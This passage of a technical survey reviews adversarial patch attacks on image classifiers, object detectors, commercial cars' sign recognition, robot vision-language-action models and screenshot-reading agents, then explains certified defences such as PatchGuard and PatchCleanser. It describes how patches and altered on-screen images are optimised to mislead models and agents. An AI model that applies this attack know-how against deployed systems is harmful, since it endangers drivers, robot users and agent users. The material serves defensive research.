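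The overall averages make both simulations look more accurate than they are. The pasted patch is only 6 points off overall because it overestimates success in some rows and underestimates it in others. The 3D model is within 1 point overall but about 15 to 17 points too high beyond 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang therefore restrict their later conclusions to shorter distances.

They then used 3D models of 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. Success was highest near the view used to make the patch and fell as the camera turned, moved around the object or backed away. Rolling the camera mattered less because it hardly changes the patch's apparent size or shape. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

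In Yuan and Zhang's rendered scenes, patches trained without random transformations almost never worked from views other than the original. Changes in geometry, such as rotation, scale and perspective, provided most of the benefit, while training only on blur, noise and compression was nearly useless. Penalties for unprintable colours and for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels had little effect, but the patches were never printed, so this comparison can't show how much those penalties help a real patch. Yuan and Zhang also left out changes in lighting, weather and motion blur.

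### Traffic signs and commercial cars

In their stop-sign tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. A car has to locate the sign without that help, and its owner sees only the whole system's final output.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks meant to hide signs from the recognition systems built into four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations tested, and their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Since two out of thirty is 6.67%, the attacks evidently worked every time in the other two combinations. An attack can therefore be very reliable against one product, but there is little reason to expect the same reliability against another.

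Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack that hides the sign in most frames can still fail. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames and the car processes 30 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the attack would hide the sign in all 30 only 4% of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the real figure would be higher, but the success rate per frame would still overstate the success rate per drive.

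The attacks probably also transferred poorly from research models to the cars' closed software, and the overall rate doesn't separate this from the effect of memory. Each combination had only three runs. The study covers only hidden signs, so it doesn't show how often a commercial car would mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

### Whether a patch leaves the rest of the scene alone

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster and leave its other outputs unchanged. An example in *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) partly supports them, because the detector Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects in a street scene with the toaster patch added.

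Liu and colleagues then trained patches on detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects, about 20,000 by their count, and then classifies each one. An attack on a single image label has little control over that many regions, so they used the detector's loss, which covers the positions of the boxes as well as their labels. A targeted patch is trained to make the detector report the patch as the only object in the picture, while an untargeted one is trained only to make the detections wrong.

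The standard score for detectors is mean average precision, or mAP. For each class, it combines the share of real objects found with the share of detections that are correct, giving more weight to confident detections. It then averages the class scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of objects.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
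|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Trained on a different image collection | 28.00 | 24.34 |

Some of these figures are unreliable, although the overall collapse is clear. The text gives the untargeted score on Faster R-CNN as 0, and the scores for individual classes on YOLO average 3.4 instead of 0.00. The target class also mattered a great deal. Patches aimed at "cow" and "tv" lowered Faster R-CNN's score to below 1, but those aimed at "bike" and "boat" left it at 24.72 and 33.50. Position made almost no difference, with scores of 25.14 for a patch in a fixed corner and 25.51 for one at random positions.

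A low mAP can result from false alarms even when the detector finds the real objects. If it finds the only dog in a photograph but also reports five false dogs on the patch with higher confidence, the real dog ranks sixth and the score for "dog" falls from 100 to about 17. False alarms on a "tv" patch should mainly lower the score for "tv", but the scores for most of the other 19 classes also fell to nearly zero, so the patch must have disrupted detections elsewhere in the picture.

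Another problem with these results is that, according to *Carpet-bombing patch*, Liu and colleagues never clipped their patches to the valid pixel range. The patches may therefore contain values that no photograph can. Such extreme values could also help explain why patches trained on one detector worked so well on the other.

*Carpet-bombing patch* tests distant effects more cleanly. It keeps patch values between 0 and 1, uses photographs in which no object touches the patch, and ignores every detection that overlaps it. The patch covers 5.8% of the image, in the top-left corner. Without a patch, the detector YOLOv2 scored 72.77. An earlier attack, designed to blind the detector, lowered the score to 52.29. The study's own patch, which disrupts the network's internal features without using any information about the task, lowered it to 59.04.

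The study also tested segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. On street scenes, a patch covering 8.6% of the image lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 78% to about 55%, excluding those under the patch. Neither test included an unoptimised patch for comparison, so some of the damage may come from putting any unfamiliar object in the scene.

A patch can therefore affect detections far from it, but the effect looks much smaller once false alarms and impossible pixel values are excluded. Brown and colleagues may still be right about a patch trained only to make a classifier output "toaster". If they meant that a detector's design protects the rest of the scene, they were wrong, and the attack on DETR described in the previous section is further evidence against that claim.

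These effects can also depend heavily on the particular network. In a test on image classifiers, the feature-disrupting patch made for ResNet-50 lowered that network's accuracy from 76.06% to 0.69%, but lowered ResNet-18's only from 70.14% to 62.99%. Faint noise over the whole image, made with the same objective, was weaker on ResNet-50, leaving 16.13% accuracy, but transferred much better to ResNet-18, leaving 33.19%.

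### Attacking a detector through its scores

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested detectors that return only boxes and confidence scores. Their attack makes a new patch for each photograph, uses the scores to estimate which changes will help, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. An attack counts as successful if the detector's confidence in its original top class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower, even if the detector still reports other classes.

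| Detector | Success | Median patch area | Success with patch fixed at 3.7% | Success with patch fixed at 14.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 8.3% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

These results do not show whether a patch can have effects at a distance, because the patch is allowed to cover the object. The program uses the correct object boxes from the image collection to favour positions on or near objects. Some successes may therefore come from hiding the object, and the study did not include a plain patch of the same size for comparison. That explanation is less convincing for Faster R-CNN, where half of the patches covered less than 1% of the picture.

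Choosing positions this way did not raise the success rate. Without the position hints, the attack succeeded on 78.9%, 89.6% and 61.3% of images, about the same as with them.

The number of queries is harder to establish, because one table gives a median of 1,079 for YOLOv5 and another gives 49 for the same attack. For Faster R-CNN, the figures are 177 and 8. The reported average fall in confidence on Faster R-CNN is 0.075. That can't be right if 89.7% of attacks met a threshold of 0.25, unless the column measures something else.

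MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed one patch and photographed it with bottles from 40 to 54 centimetres away. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle "chair" from the front and "tvmonitor" from a slight angle. It still recognised two other bottles, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced their bounding boxes. These four conditions are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Robots that follow instructions

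A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bottle", and outputs movements for a robot. It makes many decisions during a task, so an early error can put the arm in a position from which it cannot recover, but the robot can also correct a brief error. Researchers therefore measure the share of tasks the robot completes, and a lower share means a stronger attack.

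In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted one patch that would work on models other than the one used to make it. They limited the patch's area but allowed any valid colour inside it. They made their patches using versions of OpenVLA, a public robot model, and tested them on two kinds of model developed from it. They ran the tests in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with 400 runs for each average in the table. In every test, they placed the patch where it did not cover the objects the robot needed.

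| Patch | OpenVLA-oft-w, patch made on simulation-trained model | OpenVLA-oft-w, patch made on real-robot model | OpenVLA-oft, patch made on simulation-trained model | OpenVLA-oft, patch made on real-robot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.25% | 98.25% | 97.00% | 97.00% |
| Six earlier kinds | 41.25% to 69.25% | 65.00% to 91.25% | 60.75% to 78.25% | 84.50% to 90.25% |
| Lu and colleagues | 5.75% | 40.25% | 43.50% | 61.50% |

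Lu and colleagues label the columns for the real-robot model "physical", but the label refers to the data used to train the model that generated the patch. The attacked robots were still simulated, so these columns don't measure the effect of a printed patch on a real table.

The main comparison is with no patch at all, but the weaker attacks provide a partial control, because one of them left success at 91.25% in the second column. If the patches were the same size and in the same places, an unfamiliar square in view lowers this robot's success rate by only about 7 points, and the further 51-point drop under the stronger attack comes from its pattern.

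Transfer to related models is easier to explain than transfer to an unrelated one. Lu and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in a target model's visual features from those of the model they used. A large shift in one model's features should therefore tend to shift the other's. When they removed the part of the attack that causes this large shift, the success rate in the last column rose from 61.50% to 85.75%. Removing the part that draws the model's attention to the patch raised it by only 1 point, well within the margin of error for 400 runs.

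Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a physical robot. Their attack uses a textured ball with a 3-centimetre radius instead of a flat patch. They optimised the texture in simulation, alternating between two models, Pi0 and RDT, without using the models' gradients. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

| Setting | RDT, no ball | RDT, with ball | Pi0, no ball | Pi0, with ball |
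|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, clean table | 57.1% | 25.7% | 75.1% | 36.4% |
| Simulation, clutter and varied lighting | 33.5% | 2.1% | 35.4% | 1.9% |
| Real two-armed robot, five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% | 60.2% | 28.4% |

The ball reduced the real robot's success about four-fifths as much as it did in simulation on the same tasks. The attack carried over to the real world better than the printed patches on road signs would suggest, although the ball was close to the robot and usually visible to several cameras. In simulation, its effect roughly halved when it was visible to only one camera. A larger ball, with a radius of 5 centimetres, worked less well because it often extended beyond the edge of the picture.

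Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain ball. This is a serious gap because ordinary changes easily disturb these robots. Without any attack, clutter, lighting and different materials lowered Pi0's success rate from 75.1% to 35.4%, about as much as the ball did on a clean table. The texture may well cause most of the ball's effect, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of an unexpected object in the workspace.

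### A picture of a gripper as a control

Lu and colleagues noticed that one earlier type of attack produces patches that closely resemble the robot's gripper. The attack uses gradients to push the model's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. The patches might exploit subtle features of the network, or they might work because the model mistakes them for a second gripper in the wrong place.

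An ordinary picture of a gripper can help separate these explanations, much as a photograph of a toaster did for Brown and colleagues. The picture has to be the same size as the patch and appear in the same place for the same length of time. If it does as much damage as the patch, the experiment gives no evidence that the optimised details matter, and an attacker can exploit the robot's weakness without computing gradients. If the patch does more damage, the difference measures the effect of optimisation.

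The strength of the attack determines how demanding this comparison is. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used the same type of patch on the robot models π0.5 and SmolVLA in simulation. They made a separate patch for each model and showed it intermittently, either three or ten times per run. Each figure comes from 500 runs.

| Appearances of the patch | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
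|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 41.4% |
| Three | 46.8% | 18.6% |
| Ten | 26.0% | 6.2% |

When the patch appeared three times, it reduced π0.5's performance by only 7.6 percentage points. An ordinary picture could easily do more damage, but it would only have beaten a weak version of the attack. A comparison with ten appearances, or with the patch always visible, would be more informative. Even if the gripper picture clearly did more damage, that would not settle the question for Lu and colleagues' own patch, which doesn't resemble a gripper.

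### Driving planners

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, studied driving models that turn camera images into a path for the car. The four planners they tested score a fixed set of possible paths based on the images and choose the one with the highest score, with no separate safety check afterward. If braking scores 0.51 and driving on scores 0.49, lowering the first score and raising the second by just over 0.01 each changes the decision, even though the two paths are very different.

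Their attacks caused collisions in 25.8% to 50.7% of simulated scenarios, depending on the planner. The attacker changed the whole front-camera image rather than a patch, by up to 8/255 per pixel value, with full access to the model and the camera feed. This is the older kind of attack, which bounds the norm of the change but not its region, and nobody could carry it out by putting a sticker on a car.

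Bouzidi and colleagues also designed a universal patch for the back of a nearby vehicle. Its pixels may take any valid colour, and it fills half of the vehicle's bounding box. They call this attack physical, but they test it by pasting the patch into recorded camera images with random geometric changes. Yuan and Zhang's photographs show how much such a test can differ from one with a printed patch, especially at steep angles.

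### Agents that read screenshots

An agent that operates a computer from screenshots doesn't use a camera, so a picture on a web page reaches it without printing errors, shadows or odd viewing angles, although the browser or the agent may resize it. Digital experiments should therefore be a better guide to the threat to such agents than tests with printed patches.

Because screen-reading agents don't use a camera, it is also practical to make a change faint as well as confine it to a region. Very faint changes seldom survive printing, but they can survive in an image file. An attacker who controls one picture on the screen could slightly alter that picture and nothing else. Dutta and Zhang's masked attack on image classifiers had both limits and still produced the chosen label on most images.

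That result cannot be used as an estimate for agents, because an attacker needs only one wrong label from a classifier but may need a whole sequence of correct clicks or typed words to make an agent do something specific. The user's instruction and the rest of the screen also change from one moment to the next, so the same altered region would have to work across all of them. Dutta and Zhang fitted a separate perturbation to each image, which an attacker cannot do without having the screenshot in advance.

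## Defences and proofs against patches

Szegedy and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in their 2013 paper. If no layer of a network can enlarge a change by much, no small change to the image can alter the label. They calculated an upper limit on the factor by which each layer of AlexNet can stretch the L2 length of a change. For a layer with weights, this limit is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can lengthen any vector. Setting negative values to zero, as AlexNet does after most layers, can't lengthen a change, and neither can pooling.

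AlexNet's eight layers with weights can stretch a change in their input by factors of at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. These factors multiply, so together the layers could stretch a change by a factor of up to 792,792.

Suppose the correct logit leads the next highest by 10. If the list of logits moves by a length d, the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2·d. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations shorter than 10/(√2 × 792,792), or 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by one brightness level is a perturbation of length 0.004, more than 400 times longer than that. Szegedy and colleagues note that a small limit would rule out attacks, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising the limits during training to keep them small.

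Even with a much smaller limit, a guarantee based on L2 length would suit patches badly, because the network would have to withstand attacks far stronger than the patch. A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 length of about 32. The guarantee has to cover every change of that length, including one that moves all 150,528 values by about 21/255. By the earlier linear estimate, that change shifts a score about eight times as far as the patch does.

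### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues practised it, has the same mismatch. With a budget of 8/255, a network learns to keep its label when each pixel value changes by up to 0.03. A patch changes the pixel values it covers by about 0.5 on average, and the training includes no such images.

For a linear score, some protection against faint changes to the whole image would carry over to patches. If all the weights are equally large, a patch covering less than 8/255 (3.1%) of the image can't move the score further than changing every value in the image by 8/255 can, even if every value under the patch flips from 0 to 1. The argument fails for deep networks because they can be flat close to their training images and steep further out.

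Protection against patches was incomplete in all the experiments described earlier, though each experiment has a gap. Huang and colleagues' patch defeated two CLIP encoders trained under a norm budget, but its area is unknown. The ready-made patches of ImageNet-Patch lowered the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks, but they were optimised on other networks, and patches optimised directly on these three would probably do more damage. Zhong and Liu's network resisted patches much less well than scattered pixel changes, but it had been trained on the scattered changes and not on faint changes to the whole image. A cleaner test would use a patch of known size, optimised directly on a network trained under a norm budget.

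The obvious alternative is to train on patches, and Rao and colleagues designed their location search for this purpose. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, left this method out of their comparison because it can't guarantee accuracy against stronger attacks and because training on all possible patches would have exceeded their computing budget.

### Cleaning the image first

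Another approach removes the patch before the network sees the image. Optimised patches tend to contain abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so in 2018 Naseer, Khan and Porikli proposed local gradients smoothing, which suppresses pixels where such differences are large. ("Gradient" here means the difference between neighbouring pixels, and has nothing to do with the loss.) The defence replaces an image x with

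x ⊙ (1 − λg(x)),

where g(x) is the rescaled difference at each pixel, with small values set to zero, and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a pixel of 0.8 on a plain wall, where g is 0, stays at 0.8. In a busy spot where g is 0.9, it drops to 0.08.

Digital watermarking, which Hayes proposed in the same year, uses the gradient of the loss to find a dense cluster of pixels where it is large, then masks those pixels out.

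Chiang and colleagues tested both defences on ImageNet networks, placing patches only in the corners of the image. They first ran a gradient attack that ignored the defence, then one that took it into account. Local gradients smoothing lets enough gradient through for the second attack to work directly. The masking step in digital watermarking blocks too much of the gradient, so the attack applied that step when computing the output but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

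| Defence | Attack includes the defence | 42 by 42 patch | 52 by 52 patch | 60 by 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradients smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues had claimed that their defence withstood this kind of gradient approximation, so a defence that passes its inventors' adaptive test can still fail someone else's. The same doubt applies to newer defences that detect and suppress a patch, such as the one Horiba and colleagues proposed for robots in 2026.

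Cleaning also damages unpatched images. Digital watermarking always removes something, and on an unpatched image that is likely to be part of the object. In one CIFAR-10 test of this defence with 5 by 5 patches, Chiang and colleagues measured 59.3% accuracy on patched images and only 45.3% on unpatched ones. Under an attack adapted to the defence, accuracy on patched images fell to 15.6%.

### The first certificates

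Chiang and colleagues responded to this arms race with a certificate, a proof that no patch of a stated size can change the label a network gives an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. The network's accuracy on the test images cannot fall below this share under any attack with a patch of that size, even if the attacker knows the defence.

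Interval bound propagation checks one patch position at a time. Each pixel under the patch becomes an interval from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its exact value. The program then calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other class's logit, no patch at that position can succeed. A 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image has 784 positions to check.

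The intervals are usually too wide. Suppose two units both output the patch pixel p, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it does not record that the two inputs are equal. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow, which greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 47.8% clean accuracy, compared with about 89% normally for a network of that design, and 30.3% certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

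### Counting the votes a patch can reach

Robustness to a patch is much easier to prove when most of the evidence doesn't include the patch. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) trained a network to classify an image from one narrow vertical strip, with the rest blanked out. The defence runs the network on every possible strip, including those that wrap around the image's edge, and outputs the class with the most votes.

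An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips, one starting at each column. If the strips are 19 pixels wide and the patch is 42 pixels wide, a strip overlaps the patch only if it starts between 18 columns before the patch's left edge and the patch's last column, which gives 42 + 19 − 1 = 60 strips. The votes from the other 164 strips stay the same whatever the attacker puts in the patch.

In the worst case, the patch switches all 60 affected strips' votes from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap by 120. A lead of more than 120 is therefore safe. If the correct class starts with 150 votes and the runner-up with 20, the worst possible patch leaves them at 90 and 80. The proof depends only on the vote counts, so it needs no assumptions about how the network works inside.

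Levine and Feizi used strips 25 pixels wide in their own ImageNet tests. A 42-pixel patch can then affect 66 votes, so the required lead rises to 132. Their networks could also abstain on an uninformative strip or vote for several classes at once. The argument still holds because no class can gain or lose more than one vote per strip.

The guarantee depends on the attacker having to stay in one place. Levine and Feizi compare two ways of showing a network four pixels of an 8 by 8 image that contains a 3 by 3 patch. Four pixels picked at random include at least one from the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps it only 25% of the time. Neighbouring pixels are also easier to classify from. An earlier defence against scattered changes used random pixels and did poorly against patches. It had too many possible selections to try them all, so its guarantee was only probabilistic.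 With only a few hundred strips, the network can be run on every one, which allows an exact count.

On CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 patch, certified accuracy rose to 57.6%, with 83.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet with a 42 by 42 patch, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. Local gradients smoothing kept a similar 14% accuracy under Chiang and colleagues' attack, but that result covers only one attack, while the certified figure holds against all patches of that size.

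A faint change to the whole image alters every strip, so the vote count provides no guarantee against it. When Levine and Feizi tried such an attack on CIFAR-10, their defence was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### Masking the features

*PatchGuard* also limits what a patch can reach, but does so inside a network. Its case study attributes ResNet-50's weakness against patches to wide receptive fields and averaging, and the defence changes both.

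The first change is to use a network with small receptive fields. If a patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, the patch can affect a window of at most (p + r − 1)/s positions, rounded up, in each direction. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, the window is 6 by 6 on a grid about 26 positions wide, so the patch can affect at most about 5% of the features. For ResNet-50, the window would be larger than the whole grid.

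The second change replaces the average with what the paper calls robust masking. For each class, the defence sets negative local logits to zero, finds the window with the most evidence for that class, deletes it and adds up the rest. It then predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

Suppose there are five positions and a window covers one. The evidence for "cat" is 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4, and the evidence for "dog" is 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. A patch on the third position raises its dog evidence to 1,000 and cuts its cat evidence to 0. An average would now favour "dog" overwhelmingly. Robust masking deletes the 1,000 from "dog", leaving a total of 2, and one of the 4s from "cat", leaving 11.

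The proof generalises this example. The defence deletes a window containing at least as much evidence for a wrong class as the attacker adds, so that class can never end up with more than its clean evidence outside the patch. The correct class can lose the evidence in the window under the patch and in one more window that the defence deletes by mistake. If the correct class still leads after both losses, for every patch position and every wrong class, the defence certifies the image.

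On ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, *PatchGuard* reached 26.0% certified accuracy, compared with 14.0% for column voting. Clean accuracy was only 54.6%, because each of the network's features covers a region just 17 pixels wide, which leaves out much of what identifies an object.

### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moved the masking back to the image, so the defence works with any classifier. Its masks are chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

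For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, the default is a 6 by 6 grid of masks. Neighbouring masks start 33 pixels apart and each is 64 pixels wide. The extra width ensures that a patch too far right for one mask fits entirely under the next. The defence then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If the label never changes, it outputs that label.
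3. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

An image is certified if the network classifies its clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. There are 666 such pairs. This guarantees a correct output because one mask covers the patch, and under that mask the patched image is identical to the clean one, so its label is correct. The labels in step 1 therefore can't all be wrong. A wrong label can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. Step 3 could return a wrong majority label only if the correct minority label had failed step 2. That can't happen, because under the mask that covers the patch, every second mask also gives the correct label.

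The table gives results for ImageNet. Clean accuracy is for the version of each defence set up for the 2% patch.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

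PatchCleanser lowers the vision transformer's accuracy on clean images by about one point from the undefended model's 84.8%. It is also slow, taking 672 milliseconds per image in Xiang and colleagues' measurements, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Masks also hide useful parts of the image, which is a serious problem for traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images. On one network, a mask at the border gave an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four masks over the centre gave 50% to 59%. Speed-limit signs of 30, 50 and 80 look the same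 when the digits are hidden, and the defence certified none of the 651 in the test.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs partly covered by pairs of the defence's masks, and certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The gain over the full PatchCleanser method is probably smaller, because that method also trains networks on partly covered images, a step the comparison left out.

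In a test with digital patches, the better of the two new networks classified 85.7% of images correctly with the defence. The attack targeted the network without its defence, so an attacker who knew about the masks might push accuracy below 85.7%, but no patch within the assumed size could push it below the certified 60.0% on those images.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to match PatchCleanser's protection with one round of masks instead of two. It places the masks so that k of them cover any possible patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence outputs that label. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's across ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR-10, which would be the largest recent improvement. But the voting rule alone does not rule out a patch that makes a wrong label also appear exactly k times,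 so the guarantee would have to rest on some further assumption about images in which a mask covers only part of the patch. PatchCleanser uses its second round to settle such cases.

### Images that may already contain a patch

Issuing a PatchCleanser certificate requires the clean image and its true label, which are available for a test set but not to a deployed system. The system could instead check that no pair of masks changes the label the network gives the unmasked image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that if a patch has changed the label of an image that had a certificate, this check always fails, because the mask that covers the patch changes the label back. The system therefore can't issue a certificate for the patched image.

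MRCert uses up to four masks and treats images differently depending on how they respond:

- If no pair of masks changes the label, the defence treats the image as clean and outputs the label. It adds a certificate if no set of three masks changes the label either.
- Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which two more masks never change the label. That mask has presumably covered a patch. The defence outputs the label under it, with a certificate if three more masks don't change the label.
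- If no such mask exists, the defence assumes there are two patches and makes its best guess without a certificate.

If a clean image keeps its correct label under every set of four masks, it and all its patched versions receive the correct label with a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. The table compares MRCert on ImageNet with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT-CrossCert, a voting defence related to Levine and Feizi's.

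| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT-CrossCert | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT-CrossCert | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

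A 16-pixel patch covers only 0.5% of these images, and a 32-pixel patch covers 2%. At 32 pixels, MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy is well below PatchCURE's and below the 62.1% that PatchCleanser reached in 2021, but MRCert adds the results in the last column.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches. Among the images on which the patch fooled the undefended network, MRCert gave 35.1% a correct label with a certificate, and PatchCURE gave none. Across all 500, PatchCURE labelled slightly more images correctly (67.6% against 62.4%), but it gave a correct label with a certificate to 12.8%, against 44.2% for MRCert. These results are for one attack, while the 38.7% in the table applies to any one patch of that size, including patches designed with knowledge of the masks.

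A certified label may still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the clean image would have received the same label, and the network may have misclassified that image too.

### Treating the location as a variable

All these proofs check the possible patch positions one by one, or use a set of masks that covers them. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead optimises over position and content together to find the attack that most favours a chosen wrong class over the correct one. If the wrong class still scores below the correct one under that attack, the image is safe from attacks targeting that class.

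One method divides the image into non-overlapping groups of four pixels. Each group has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the group and 0 if not, and these variables must add up to k, the number of groups the attacker may change. The change within each chosen group can have an L2 norm of at most ε. The method also uses semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with looser conditions that an optimiser can handle.

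The yes-or-no variables make the problem slow to solve, so Nakagawa and colleagues replace them with a single Group-Lasso constraint: the L2 norms of the changes to each group may add up to at most kε. With k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker may change one group by 0.1 or two groups by 0.05 each. The second option isn't a real patch attack, but the larger set still contains every real one, so if the optimiser finds no successful attack in it, no real patch attack can succeed. An ordinary L2 budget of 0.1 would be looser, since it allows two groups to change by 0.07 each.

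The shortcut fills the gaps between the separate sets of patch attacks, which together are not convex. With k = 1, it adds the images that lie between attacks on different groups and almost nothing else. A linear score has the same worst case on the original and enlarged sets, which probably helps explain why the shortcut is so accurate. In a test with images of 5 by 5 pixels, it changed the optimiser's result by an average of 0.34%. For the largest network in the timing test, it cut the time from 116 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

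The new method's best verification rate was 91%, measured on 100 MNIST digits with one target class and an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 20 units each. Earlier verifiers reached at most 70% on that network. Part of the improvement comes from the new method having fewer attacks to rule out, since the earlier verifiers assume changes to the whole image. On a normally trained network with three hidden layers of 100 units, two of the earlier verifiers reached 84% and the new method reached 69%.

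The 91% also can't be compared with PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. The L2 limit ε was 0.1 for each group of four pixels, while a real patch could change four greyscale pixels by up to 2. The groups are fixed, so a small patch that straddles a border counts as a change to several groups. The method shows how a verifier can handle location efficiently, but so far only on networks far smaller than those people use for photographs.

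### Outside the guarantee

Most of these certificates assume a patch covering 2% or 3% of the image, but Brown and colleagues' toaster patch had to cover about 10% to succeed 90% of the time. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a 64 by 64 patch (8% of the image) and to 20.5% for a 112 by 112 patch (a quarter of the image). *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies 29.9% to 57.3% of samples against patches 96 pixels wide, but it guarantees only that the correct label stays among the network's top few answers.

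The defender also has to choose the maximum patch size in advance. Overestimating it gradually lowers certified accuracy, and the guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than the estimate. The size is measured in pixels, so a sticker on a road sign can be within the limit from far away but exceed it as a car approaches. The proofs cover any colours inside the patch, so they still hold if a printer or camera alters those colours. But they require everything outside the patch to stay the same, so they don't hold if the sticker casts a shadow on the area around it.

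Other shapes and additional patches require more masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It certified 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

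Nearly all of this work concerns one label for one image, although researchers have extended the strip method to segmentation. A certificate for a single frame's label doesn't guarantee that a detector will find every object, or that a robot or screen-reading agent will complete its task.
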